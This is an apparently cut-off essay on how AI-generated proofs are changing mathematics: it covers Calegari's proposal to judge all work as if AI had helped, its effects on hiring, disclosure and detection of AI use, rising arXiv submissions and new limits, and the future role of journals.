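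Calegari believes that many mathematicians are badly prepared for such work. He writes that he is increasingly uneasy about how often colleagues at every level cannot explain to someone even slightly outside their field why their work is interesting. He blames a profession that has favoured narrow technical skill over a larger vision. Specialists can get by without being able to explain why their work matters while everyone in their field is stuck on the same conjecture. But if a machine can prove ten statements in a week, somebody has to say which of them are worth having and why.

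### Will AI choose the problems too?

Others agree with Calegari about what will be scarce. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft plan for the Netherlands, names imagination as the main bottleneck now that proofs are plentiful. The Live Science opinion piece *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* says the main bottleneck is judgement about which questions matter. But if AI also gets better at imagination and judgement, Calegari has only told mathematicians to move to the next work that machines will take over.

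Jacob Tsimerman expects roughly that. He won a Fields Medal in July and announced at the winners' press conference that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He told Understanding AI that AI would very shortly be "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". He was sceptical of the view, held by several people at the congress, that machines would remain poor at theory-building, the invention of new definitions and frameworks. He pointed out that people had said a machine that could talk would never do mathematics, and later that one that could do competition problems would never do research.

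Yu Deng, Calegari's colleague at Chicago, who won a Fields Medal at the same congress, predicted that people would keep coming up with theories and ideas while AI handled the technical details. As AI improved, he said, mathematicians would redefine what counts as a technical detail. Many of the others interviewed held similar views. Ellenberg had made the same point in a 2014 book, comparing mathematicians to action heroes outrunning a fireball.

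AI's progress in mathematics has sped up since July. According to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, Tao suggested in October that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could not be expected before 2050 and would need a new kind of AI and new mathematics, but the proof came the following month. This is a warning to anyone, including Deng, who names a task that AI will not manage for decades.

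Still, proving the Riemann hypothesis is different from seeing that it was worth asking about, as Bernhard Riemann did in 1859, and there is much less evidence on whether AI can do the second. OpenAI produced the October results with simple prompts on problems that were already open, as the blog post *Slopocalypse* notes, and people had posed the famous ones. After the Riemann proof, a professor with 45 years in mathematics argued in CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026) that today's models would not have asked the questions behind compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets an MRI scanner build a picture from far fewer measurements. He may be right, but nobody can rerun that history to check.

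AI is stronger in breadth. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) sorted AI's results so far into counterexamples and known techniques applied to new problems. The article presented this as a sign of AI's limits, but Calegari recommends applying techniques from one field in another, and a model trained on the literature of every field has an advantage over any human in doing that. Schwartz's projects also support this, since AI helped find the new applications as well as solve the integrals.

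AI's record at explaining proofs is mixed. The anonymous tenure-track mathematician whose essay appears in Planet Musings has been asking GPT to explain proofs for over a year and finds that it does a phenomenal job. But when Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof, it ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. However, the proof's Lean code soon shrank from 17 million lines to 300,000, and with more extreme shortening to 76,000, as Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports. AI may be good at explaining what people already understand but bad at explaining its own hardest proofs, though that weakness could be temporary.

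Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) warns that anyone who hopes AI is inherently incapable of posing problems, writing exposition or building theories will be disappointed. The programmer Fernando Borretti goes further in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians* (2026). He predicts that a person who directs the machines will one day get worse results than a person who just gives them a proof checker and pays the bill. He thinks the frontier will eventually be so far from elementary mathematics that nobody could reach it in a lifetime of study.

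Cohn gives a reason to keep learning even then: people who lack understanding cannot work out what they need to know. People have to understand a subject fairly well to ask a machine a useful question about it. This is a good argument for having mathematicians, though perhaps not for having as many as now.

Even if Tsimerman is right, Calegari's advice to learn a second field and ask larger questions is better than spending the next few years competing with AI to prove well-known conjectures. AI may eventually overtake mathematicians who follow his advice, but it has probably already overtaken those who compete with it on such conjectures.

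### Ambition without tenure

The advice is harder to follow for people who are still learning to choose problems. Defector argues that mathematicians acquire taste, their sense of which questions and methods are promising, by struggling with open conjectures. Calegari, for example, saw beyond the irrationality of ζ(3) after decades of thinking about one proof. A student who can skip every obstacle may never develop that taste. Understanding AI notes that AI can increasingly solve the manageable problems that supervisors used to give students for practice.

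Whether this advice helps also depends on why someone does mathematics. Calegari wants to know what ζ(3) is, and he would presumably be delighted if a machine told him. Tsimerman most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). Telling him to be more ambitious doesn't help much, because he is already about as ambitious as a mathematician can be. A different answer appeared on Tao's blog the day after Calegari's essay. In *Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era*, Karthik C. S., Sahai and Xue (2026) suggest that if mathematicians cannot separate the worth of their work from results and displays of individual ability, the problem may be how they think of the work.

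Calegari addressed his remark to experienced mathematicians, who can act on it with the least risk to their careers. A tenured professor can spend five years on an idea that fails and still have a job, but a postdoc on a two- or three-year contract needs results before it ends. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University told Understanding AI that people early in their careers are generally more anxious because they are less established. In *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, Hampshire (2026), writing as an aspiring mathematician, says that nobody will pay people to appraise and explain machine proofs, except perhaps a few of the old guard.

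Money and connections also affect who can use AI to try new directions. Neckrasov pays $200 a month for his AI tools, which is a lot for a graduate student, and the strongest models are not for sale. Strassler complains in Planet Musings that some scientists get access through personal contacts with the companies, which divides the field into haves and have-nots. AI has made trying a new direction easier most of all for people who already had the most freedom to do so.

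Younger mathematicians have some advantages. They have invested less in one speciality, and Neckrasov used AI more aggressively than anyone else the reporter met. The anonymous writer on the tenure track also had plenty of results, but could not be sure what a department would count. Calegari wants departments to hire for breadth and vision, but until they do, an ambitious young mathematician is risking a career on hiring criteria that departments have not yet adopted.

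## What does it mean to judge all work as if AI had helped?

Calegari's case for new hiring criteria starts from the as-if rule, under which all mathematical work is judged as if AI had helped, whoever did it. According to news.at's summary, the rule requires authors to explain why a result is interesting and how it fits into the subject.

Under the as-if rule, a reader sets aside how the author found the proof and considers what the paper would be worth if a machine had found it. The rule doesn't accuse anyone of using AI or count AI help against an author. A paper on which AI did most of the work can still do well if the author can show what it is good for. But authors no longer get automatic credit for difficulty. Proving a hard statement used to be enough, because people took its difficulty as a sign that the author was good and that the statement was worth proving.

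Kit Yates, a mathematical biologist at the University of Bath, gives a deliberately simple example in Live Science of what can go wrong without an explanation. A machine could prove that the square of any multiple of 2 is a multiple of 4, then that the square of any multiple of 3 is a multiple of 9, and so on forever. These theorems are all correct, but they all follow from one idea, (kn)² = k²n². An author who had to explain how the fiftieth theorem connects with the rest of the subject would have to admit that one line covers all of them. Real cases are harder to spot, since few readers know a speciality well enough to see that two results are variations on the same idea. The author is best placed to know, so it makes sense to make the author responsible for explaining how the results are connected.

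### A presumption, a higher bar, or a decision not to ask

"As if AI had helped" could mean three things. It could mean that readers assume AI helped, because it usually does, unless the author shows otherwise. It could mean a higher standard, under which a paper has to offer more than a machine could supply on request, such as a new idea, a useful definition or a good explanation. Or it could mean that journals and committees stop asking who used AI.

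Suppose a mathematician spends two years, without AI, on a long calculation that settles a question few people care about, and has dated notebooks to prove it. If the rule is a presumption that AI helped, she can rebut it with the notebooks and get full credit for a difficult piece of work. If it is a higher bar, the notebooks don't help her, because a machine could have done the calculation and she still has to explain why anyone should want it. If the rule means that journals and committees no longer ask whether AI helped, they won't consider the notebooks.

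The wording in news.at fits the higher bar best, and the presumption that AI helped works better as a reason for that rule than as the rule itself. If Calegari only wanted readers to presume AI help, he would more naturally let authors present evidence against it than make them explain why their results matter. The decision not to ask who used AI also follows from the higher bar, at least for judging papers, since there is little point in finding out if the answer changes nothing.

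A higher bar would also change which theorems bring credit. Bessis's theorem, where the hard part was finding the right definitions, would earn more credit than a theorem with familiar definitions and a long technical proof. But mathematicians may not apply the higher bar even if they agree with it. In a comment on his blog, Bessis observes that many of them are happy to value teaching and exposition but still defer to displays of theorem-proving when they hire. He adds that there are hardly any big prizes or prestigious careers for anything other than proving theorems.

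### Why a hard proof is weaker evidence than it was

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *芝加哥大学教授：AI 时代数学人才招聘将更看重研究愿景与表达能力* that Calegari worries junior research posts will go to students who got their results largely by having AI generate proofs. He also criticises "lazy" committees that used to hire based on a single paper or result, which AI could now have produced.

An invented example shows why that shortcut used to work and why it may not any more. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 200 of them are strong mathematicians. Before AI, 60% of the strong mathematicians and 5% of the others have a strong paper. With AI, those figures rise to 90% and 70%.

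| Invented example | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong candidates who have a strong paper | 120 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Other candidates who have a strong paper | 40 of 800 | 560 of 800 |
| Chance that someone with a strong paper is strong | 75% | 24% |
| Chance that someone without one is strong | 10% | 8% |

Before AI, a committee that saw a strong paper could be fairly confident that its author was a strong candidate. With AI, the paper raises the chance that the candidate is strong from 20% to only 24%. The candidates are no worse at mathematics, and more of the strong ones have a strong paper than before. But the paper is now weak evidence because so many of the other candidates have one too. Strong candidates used to be 12 times as likely as the others to have a strong paper, and now they are about 1.3 times as likely.

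Candidates can't stop producing such papers because, as the bottom row of the table shows, a candidate without one still looks weak. Everyone therefore needs one, even though having one proves very little.

The size of the drop depends on how much AI helps weaker candidates. If their rate rose only to 20%, a candidate with a strong paper would still have a 53% chance of being strong. Nobody knows the true rates, and they probably differ between fields. But a case from July shows that a machine can match a specialist's paper. In *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) describes how Ronnie Cheng finished a paper in matroid theory, a branch of combinatorics, and gave the same project to an AI system called Danus before making the paper public. Without access to Cheng's work, Danus found an equivalent proof and wrote its own paper. A committee that saw only the mathematics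 would have had trouble telling which proof came from the person.

There is also some evidence from other labour markets. Pal and Park (2026), in *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI*, cite a study by Galdin and Silbert, who used data from an online labour platform and estimated that employers become worse at identifying able workers when AI makes written applications uninformative. But Pal and Park also cite Cowgill and colleagues, who found that applicants' use of AI can make selection either more or less accurate, depending on the circumstances.

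Pal and Park contribute a mathematical model in which applicants react to what recruiters reward. Applicants choose between studying their field deeply and studying it shallowly with AI. Recruiters see how many papers each applicant has and the result of an imperfect test of understanding, such as an interview. If recruiters value papers enough to hire on papers alone, nobody studies deeply, however accurate the test is.

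Even recruiters who care a great deal about understanding can fail to get it. If they expect all applicants to have studied shallowly, they attribute a passed test to luck and reject the applicant. Deep study then goes unrewarded, so nobody does it, which confirms the recruiters' expectation. A single department cannot change this, because applicants will study deeply only if enough departments reward it. Pal and Park therefore think departments should jointly commit in advance to rewarding demonstrated understanding. This is a good argument for the profession-wide rule Calegari wants over separate departmental policies. However, the model assumes that people never gain understanding from using AI, which rules out the broader mathematicians Calegari hopes AI will help create.

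### Could authors disclose what AI did?

Many mathematicians would rather ask authors how they used AI than judge all work as if AI had helped. The main statement of this view is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which a 16-person working group published in June. The International Mathematical Union, the discipline's world body, has endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed. The group wants every paper to include a section headed "Tool and computational resource disclosure". Human authors remain solely responsible for the correctness of the arguments and for citing earlier work. Many journals and publishers have their own guidelines, and the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics issued the second version of its AI policy in May.

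Disclosure is compatible with Calegari's demand for an explanation. Yates wants journals to require authors to explain what is new, why it matters and what role AI played. A referee who knows that a model wrote a proof can look for the kinds of mistake that models make, and other researchers can learn which tools work. Disclosure is much less useful for deciding how much credit an author deserves.

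One difficulty is that "we used AI" can mean almost anything. Tao discloses in a note above Calegari's essay that AI converted the text from another file format. Pal and Park disclose that they used Claude Opus 5.5 to help with code and to check their analysis of the model, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 to help review and revise their work. A reader still cannot tell whether Claude's check found nothing or caught an error that would have undermined the main result.

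NWQuantum's *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* reports that AI's role varied widely across the researchers' own papers. For one paper, they already knew the outlines of the proofs, and AI filled in the details. For more recent papers, AI contributed key ideas.

Sometimes even the author doesn't know whether an idea came from AI. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs, almost all of them before the October release. One respondent found it hard to tell whether an idea came from the AI or had occurred to them while discussing the problem with it. The three mathematicians present the survey as an informal temperature check, so the comments show what worries people but not how common each worry is.

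Authors may also lie about using AI. A doctoral student who avoids AI told Brandenberger and colleagues that people did not seem truthful when disclosing how much they had used it. That is one person's impression, but the incentive to lie is obvious. If committees discount work done with AI, authors who disclose their use will get less credit than those who hide it.

If even a small share of candidates lie about using AI, a claim of "no AI" becomes much less reliable. In the invented example, 740 candidates have a strong paper. Suppose that 40 of them wrote it without AI, and that 30 of those 40 are strong candidates. If everyone tells the truth, a candidate who claims "no AI" has a 75% chance of being strong, so a committee can rely on that claim as much as it once relied on the paper itself. Now suppose that one in ten of the other 700 lies and also claims "no AI". That adds 70 people,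 of whom about 15 are strong, and the chance falls to 41%.

The as-if rule removes this reason to lie, because admitting to AI help does not affect how the work is judged. If journals adopted it, they might get more honest disclosures than they do now.

### Could anyone detect it?

Journals and committees could instead try to find out for themselves whether AI had helped. In July, Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) carried a letter from a philosophy professor who was refereeing a paper in their own area. Within about 20 minutes, the professor was completely convinced that AI had written most or all of it. The editor disagreed, or was at least less sure, and the professor had to write comments on a paper that might have had no human author. The letter doesn't establish who was right, but it shows that two experienced readers can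 reach different conclusions about the same text.

Software would have to be extremely accurate to do much better. Suppose a program catches 90% of the papers written with AI and wrongly flags only 5% of the others. Among the 740 papers in the example, it would miss 70 of the 700 written with AI and clear 38 of the 40 written without it. Nearly two-thirds of the papers that passed would have been written with AI, and two innocent authors would have to defend themselves.

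Detectors have a further problem in mathematics because they examine the prose, while credit is mostly for the proof. If someone gets a proof from a model and writes it up by hand, there is no AI text to find, but there may be a lot if someone works out a proof alone and then asks a model to correct the English. A committee that relied on a detector could easily credit the wrong person.

### Separate standards and separate tracks

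Some mathematicians want stricter rules for AI work. In November 2025, Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University ended a talk with a slide proposing that AI-written proofs come with a machine-checked version. Buzzard (2025) shared the slide in *Discussion*, a thread on the Lean users' forum. Jason Rute called the slide provocative and was not sure he agreed with the solution, but he was glad someone had raised the problem.

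Capucci (2025) defended the proposal in *Category Theory*, another online forum. Mathematicians trust one another partly because they have trained under people they trust, and because they stake their reputations on what they publish. A machine has no such training and no reputation, and it produces far too much for people to check every proof by hand.

This is a sensible reason to distrust a proof that nobody vouches for. It is weaker when a mathematician signs the paper, because that person's reputation is at stake, as the Leiden group insists. A stricter standard for AI proofs also works only if journals know which proofs those are. Authors could avoid the extra check by not disclosing their use of AI, so the standard would mainly burden honest people. A journal worried about errors would do better to apply the same checks to every paper. It may have little choice, because according to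 *Hostages* (2026) it isn't feasible to referee AI-written papers without AI. If that is true and referees cannot tell which papers are AI-written, they will need AI for all of them.

Weinreich proposes separate tracks for people as well as for papers. Departments would reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid AI and give AI-free papers more weight in promotion and tenure decisions. Weinreich and Calegari agree that a paper used to show that its author had practised mathematics and had come to understand one piece of it completely, and that because of AI it no longer does. Calegari would stop relying on papers as evidence of this, whereas Weinreich wants to make them reliable again by keeping AI out. By Weinreich's reasoning, the best mathematicians will have to avoid AI to show one another what they can do.

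Reserved posts could preserve a group of people who can do research without AI, which the as-if rule does nothing to ensure. But a department would have to define what counts as avoiding AI and check that people did. Weinreich suggests that mathematicians work out definitions of "AI vegetarian" and "AI vegan". Even people who sincerely wanted to avoid AI would find it difficult. One of the young researchers surveyed was trying to keep AI out of a project, but when they looked things up on Google, Gemini would sometimes "accidentally" give them something useful. A hiring committee reading several hundred applications from strangers would not know who does without AI, though colleagues who work together every day might.

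### Judging the paper and judging the person

Journals seem to be moving towards ignoring AI use, though perhaps not because of Calegari. In September, Baker, who sits on several editorial boards, described intense discussions about AI over the previous months. He saw a consensus emerging that journals should primarily judge the quality of the mathematics rather than how much AI contributed to it.

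Baker agrees, but he points out that if journals don't distinguish between human and AI contributions, perhaps hiring, tenure and prize committees will have to. Journals can still pick out good papers while ignoring who did the work, but committees can no longer assume that someone who publishes a good paper is a good mathematician.

The as-if rule therefore works differently for papers and for people. A theorem is just as useful to its readers whoever proved it, so an editor can apply the rule and make a decision. A hiring committee has to predict what someone will do over the next thirty years. The rule limits what the committee can conclude from a publication list, but the committee still has to find better evidence, for instance by talking to the candidate. Etingof and Gerovitch take a similar position in the abstract of their essay, where they propose that departments stop treating papers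 alone as decisive evidence of ability.

Judging all work as if AI had helped is more awkward for prizes, because they reward someone for doing a particular thing. Suppose one mathematician finds the key idea of a proof after ten years and another gets the same idea from a model in an afternoon. An editor can reasonably treat the two papers alike, but a prize committee that treated the two mathematicians alike would have trouble explaining what it was rewarding.

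### Who loses under the rule?

Mathematicians who avoid AI have an obvious complaint about the as-if rule. The doctoral student who doubted other people's disclosures thinks that handing the thinking to a machine at this critical stage of becoming a mathematician would do lasting harm. Meanwhile, students who use AI have more publications and may look more attractive to employers. Another young researcher tried AI on a lemma and called it "a complete and utter waste of time and money". This researcher, who has not yet made a name in mathematics, fears harm to their reputation if people assume that everyone uses AI unless shown otherwise, and the as-if rule would make a similar assumption official.

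These two researchers are already losing out, though. Committees that count papers favour whoever produces the most, and a higher bar would reduce that advantage. Someone with two papers who can explain why they matter would fare better against someone who has ten and cannot. If readers apply the rule to everyone, from students to Fields medallists, it doesn't insult anyone in particular. People who avoid AI would be better off than they are now, but worse off than if committees could believe that they hadn't used it.

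Access to good models is also unequal. Of the 181 respondents who answered a question about how they paid for AI subscriptions, 62% covered at least part of the cost themselves. Departments or universities helped 23%, advisers or research groups helped 20%, and AI companies gave 12% free access. One respondent feared that if hiring criteria stay the same, the job market will become a class struggle between those who can afford the most powerful models and those who cannot.

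The as-if rule helps here by giving less credit for a proof that money can buy. But it makes no allowance for someone who proved a comparable theorem with a free model or with none. People who can pay would also keep an advantage in learning other fields. Departments that want a fair comparison will have to pay for access themselves. Pal and Park, for example, thank Harvard for providing their access.

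The most painful loss is credit for hard work that someone did alone. One respondent had spent countless hours on papers before AI was any good, and felt that these had lost value because a single prompt could probably reproduce many of them. They are still just as good as evidence of ability, because a paper written then was more likely to reflect its author's own ability, and a committee can check the date. The date doesn't help with new papers, and Pal and Park's model gives reason for caution there.

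In one of the model's stable outcomes, recruiters treat a long publication list as a sign of shallow study and reject everyone who has one, even if they pass the test. The most talented applicants are productive whatever they do, so they cannot avoid the suspicion. This leaves them no reason to study deeply, which makes the suspicion correct. The model also allows other outcomes, but a committee that treated "as if AI had helped" as a penalty could produce one like this. In the invented example, a strong paper is poor evidence that an applicant is strong, but it doesn't suggest that the applicant is weak.

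Calegari's rule does give the person who worked alone one advantage, which is credit for what the work taught them, though not for the work itself. Another respondent compares an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. You can walk across and trust every plank, but you have never been in the valley below and don't know why the bridge had to be there. Someone who has spent years on the problem knows which approaches fail and why, and can put that into the explanation.

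This would not be enough for Weinreich, who compares mathematicians to athletes, whose job is to play their sport well and not only to win. Mountaineers similarly give special credit for climbing Everest without bottled oxygen. Mathematicians could honour unaided proofs in this way, but they would have to take the author's word that no AI had helped much more often than climbers have to take each other's word about oxygen.

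### What if AI writes the explanation too?

If a model can write the proof, it can also write a page on why the result is interesting. *Academic Reviewing Is Not Fun Anymore* (2026) recalls that reviewers used to be able to tell a bad paper just from its looks, but since language models arrived, everything looks plausible. A required explanation could lose its value as evidence just as the proof did. If 20% of candidates are strong, and 95% of them and 80% of the others can submit a convincing explanation, then submitting one raises the chance that a candidate is strong to only 23%.

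Weinreich illustrates the problem with an old chess trick. A novice plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice is guaranteed either one win and one loss or two draws, without understanding any of the moves. An author who submits a machine's proof along with the same machine's account of why it matters has done much the same. Even experts use AI to explain results. When Tao published an explanation of an AI-found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, he disclosed that he was reporting AI-generated thoughts.

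This matters less for judging papers than it seems, because a true and clear explanation helps readers whoever wrote it. One of the young researchers surveyed needed to understand a fully AI-generated paper closely related to their own project. They could not even understand the statement of the main theorem, and none of the human authors could clarify much, so the project stalled for several weeks. If the journal or server had required a good explanation first, the researcher would have been better off even if a machine had written it. The rule also gives referees specific claims to check. If an author claims that a theorem answers a question in a neighbouring field, a specialist in that field can say whether it does.

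The objection is right when it comes to judging people, and a written explanation should count for little more than the proof. *The Dialectical Theorem*, an essay from October 2026, offers a partial answer. It predicts that mathematicians will need excellent communication skills and a continuing record of adding to human understanding, which could include explaining mathematics made by AI. A record built up over years in front of other people is harder to fake than a page of text. The essay half-jokingly calls its set of predictions the "Hiring Value Theorem" and notes that future hiring seasons will confirm or refute it. Given what Bessis says about how mathematicians hire, either result is possible.

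## What should journals publish, and are they still needed?

Under the as-if rule, a new proof would no longer be enough to get a paper published. Calegari wants journals to choose papers for their exposition, ideas and context instead. If editors can't do that, he suggests giving up journals, at least for a while. News.at calls this the more radical option.

He also thinks that many papers on arXiv should not be published. The German wording in news.at leaves open whether he means authors should not post them or journals should not accept them. He very probably means journals, because the remark comes in a sentence about what journals should do, and the next sentence is about editors who fail to do it. Editors also have no control over what people post on arXiv.

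Craven (2026), a professor at the University of Birmingham, writes in *Where will all the papers go?* that he can press a button and get a respectable 20-page paper on a minor problem in his area. He says that in a day he could probably produce two minor but useful papers and read them carefully enough to believe that any remaining errors were subtle. An editor who asks only whether a paper is correct and new has little reason to reject these. An editor who followed Calegari would ask what a reader learns from them, and would reject most of them even if they were entirely correct.

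Rejected papers would still need somewhere to go. Goldman (2026), in *Do We Still Need Mathematical Journals?*, suggests arXiv for papers that someone has made understandable and a new site, Hexagon, for raw material. According to RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*, Hexagon collects "pre-preprints", AI-generated papers that people have yet to check and understand. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, Tao makes a similar case for keeping the two apart, comparing journals to old, narrow streets and AI proofs to cars. He says AI proofs often don't suit journals because they don't explain how someone arrived at the result. He would rather build separate libraries of rough proofs for people to refine than train AI to write publishable papers.

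Journals could also publish papers that contain no new theorem. Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics site 3Blue1Brown, wants mathematicians to define "motivated explanation" more firmly. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), he proposes that a new and compelling motivated explanation should earn academic credit similar to what proving an open problem has earned until now.

People agree less about what makes exposition good than about whether a proof settles a famous question. Philosophers already have this problem. Crooked Timber's *On the demise of Contemporary Professional Mathematics* (2026) explains that they have no agreed list of important open questions. Since good jobs are scarce, many of them manufacture prestige by keeping acceptance rates at the top journals very low. Mathematicians agree far more about which problems matter, but AI is solving many of those problems. Calegari's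 demand that authors explain their results would help a little, because it would give editors specific claims to accept or dispute.

### How many papers are there?

arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024, so the monthly figure took eight years to double. It then almost doubled again in two years, to a record 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Most of that increase came in the last twelve months, since the figure for September 2025 was 26,646. The September papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and moderators.

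Those totals cover every subject on the server. In mathematics, Craven reports a rise from 4,040 papers in January 2026 to 6,307 in August, an increase of 56%, though comparing two single months gives only a rough measure of growth. He expects more than twice as many papers in January 2027 as in January 2026.

Submissions have grown more in some fields than in others. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Amit Harlev (2026), a doctoral student at Cornell, charts monthly submissions in combinatorics, the study of finite structures such as networks. Harlev finds that submissions have almost doubled since 2025 in the most affected fields, including combinatorics. Algebraic geometry has grown less, though its curve has recently begun to look like the one for combinatorics. Harlev does not know how much of the growth is slop and how much comes from people solving problems faster.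 The distinction makes little difference to journals, because somebody has to read both kinds of paper.

Figures on refereeing itself are scarcer, but waits were already long before most of these papers arrived. Goldman cites a 2025 American Mathematical Society report on how long journals take to accept a paper after the author submits it. The median was 17 months at *Annals of Applied Probability*, 16.4 at *Algebra & Number Theory*, 14.4 at *Analysis & PDE* and 12.2 at *Advances in Mathematics*.

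More papers do not bring more referees. Craven points out that editors choose referees from people they know or can find through a quick search. If editors avoid anyone who mostly publishes AI-written papers, the extra work falls on the same experts as before. If they can't identify those people, they may send a paper to someone who isn't an expert.

The flood of papers also upsets the informal bargain behind refereeing, in which people check other people's papers because they want someone to check theirs. If each paper needs one referee, someone who writes two papers a year can do their share by refereeing two, but someone who releases ten a semester would have to referee twenty a year. Goldman will no longer spend hours on the tedious work of checking papers, particularly for journals that forbid him to use language models.

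Editors will have to adopt part of Calegari's proposal anyway. If a journal that accepts 200 of 1,000 submissions starts receiving 2,000, it must either publish 400 papers or reject 90% of submissions. Unless journals grow, they will publish a smaller share of the papers on arXiv, and editors can decide only how to select them.

### New rules in 2026

arXiv acted first. In May it announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI-generated text without checking it. ETV Bharat (2026) lists the sort of evidence that counts, such as references to papers that do not exist or a chatbot's comments left in the manuscript. Since 1 October, each person may also submit only two papers per calendar month. Rejected papers count towards the limit, because moderators spend time on those too, and an older rule allows no more than three papers under consideration at once. Boboris calls the monthly limit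 a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what good practice now looks like.

The limit of two papers a month will stop someone who uploads dozens, and that may be its main purpose. According to The Insider, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. But the limit still allows 24 papers a year, far more than most mathematicians write. A joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the rule by taking turns to upload.

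The problem may no longer lie mainly with outsiders. An earlier article by Data & Society attributed the surge to new submitters who had learned in minutes how to produce something that looked like a research paper, rather than to long-standing contributors. But Craven is a professor, and his two papers a day would be useful.

Avasthi (2026) objects to the reasoning behind the limit. AI removed the natural limit on how fast people could write papers, and arXiv has replaced it with one based on how much time its volunteers have. The amount of science that enters the record each month then depends on moderators rather than on how much science people do. This is a fair description, though without moderation readers would have to do the sorting themselves. In *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?*, Mark Hahnel (2026) of the repository Figshare would let everyone publish,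 but wants every work to carry a visible label showing who or what has checked it. He also wants institutions to reward the people who do the checking.

Harlev's examples of changes at journals and conferences come from machine learning, where the flood of papers arrived earlier. The NeurIPS conference has cracked down on AI-written papers in one of its tracks. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* now puts more emphasis on clear writing when deciding what to accept, and limits how many papers an author may submit each year. The ICLR conference has also introduced a quota. Mathematics editors could adopt the rule on clear writing almost unchanged, and it is close to what Calegari wants. A quota could improve exposition indirectly, because an author who can submit only a few papers has a reason to choose the best and finish them properly.

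### What can AI and Lean take over?

Goldman, a research director at the French research organisation CNRS, thinks that journals now serve only to produce a metric for hiring and promotion. He reaches this conclusion by going through a list of journals' functions that Michael Clarke drew up in 2010.

Journals once distributed papers and established who had proved something first. arXiv has done both since long before AI, but it has started to rely on journals. Authors returning from a one-year ban must have their papers accepted by a peer-reviewed journal or conference before arXiv will post them. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* describes a similar rule for review articles and position papers in computer science. If journals disappeared, arXiv would need another way to decide whom to trust.

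Machines can probably take over most of the checking. Goldman says that many referees skim the introduction and write a hasty report after leaving the paper untouched for months, and that he now trusts a language model's audit more than a human's, including his own. Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich has figures on what AI review finds, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). He compared 656 arXiv papers from before August 2026 with 137 from August and September, looking for counterexamples to what the papers claimed:

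| Result of the AI review | Before August 2026 | August–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Clear intention, but the literal wording fails | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major error: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |

The last row amounts to 39 papers in the first group and only two in the second, compared with about eight at the earlier rate. Many colleagues have told Gehrunger that they now run drafts through an AI model before posting them, which could explain the drop. This practice could also make the drop overstate the improvement. If authors use much the same models as Gehrunger, they will have fixed exactly the errors he can find, and errors the models miss may be as common as ever.

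Lean gives a much stronger guarantee, but someone still has to confirm that the code states the theorem in the paper. That takes far less work than checking the whole proof, so a referee could spend the time saved judging whether the paper is worth reading.

It is less clear that AI can replace the referee as a reader. Craven says one of a journal's two purposes is that a human has, hopefully, read the paper and suggested improvements. Authors can also get suggestions from a model before they submit. But if journals are going to select for exposition, they need to know whether a person who did not write the paper can follow it, and the simplest test is to ask such a person to read it.

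Specialists hardly need journals to choose what to read. Goldman hears about new papers through arXiv, colleagues and seminars, and by the time a journal accepts one, people in the field often know whether it matters. This worked when a person could keep up with arXiv, but Kevin Buzzard now finds it impossible to look through all the new papers each day without AI tools to pick out the best, according to RMF24.

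Patrick Morris, a postdoc in Barcelona, would rather have more people select the results worth reading about. In *Let's stop writing papers…*, Morris (2026) calls for blogs, podcasts and newsletters that pick out new results, put them in context and tell readers why they should care. He names the Bourbaki seminar, a long-running series of talks in Paris on other people's recent work, as one of the few places that already do this. A journal of the kind Calegari proposes would do much the same, except that authors would write the explanations themselves.

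The remaining function of journals is to provide a certificate that employers use. Craven compares it to a stamp, and says that funders, promotion committees and the panels that assess research in British universities treat a paper without one as worthless. Goldman cites several long-standing appeals not to use publication as a measure of quality, including the International Mathematical Union's 2014 statement on how to evaluate individuals. Hiring committees still rely heavily on publication.

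AI is also making a journal's stamp of approval less reliable. Criminal businesses known as paper mills already write fake papers and sell them to scientists. In *A new type of paper mill*, Dolores-Cuenca (2026) cites an estimate that at least 2% of submissions across the sciences come from them. He warns that a mill could train AI to generate important-looking questions, have other AI systems attempt them all, and sell the papers on the few that worked. Neither a referee nor Lean would catch these papers, because the theorems would be true.

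Journals also benefit their authors. Goldman notes that academics have great freedom and very little feedback, and an acceptance letter is one of the few times anyone tells them they have done well. He suspects that the lack of structure contributes to mental health problems among his colleagues. He still doesn't think this benefit is reason enough to keep journals.

### Workshops in place of journals

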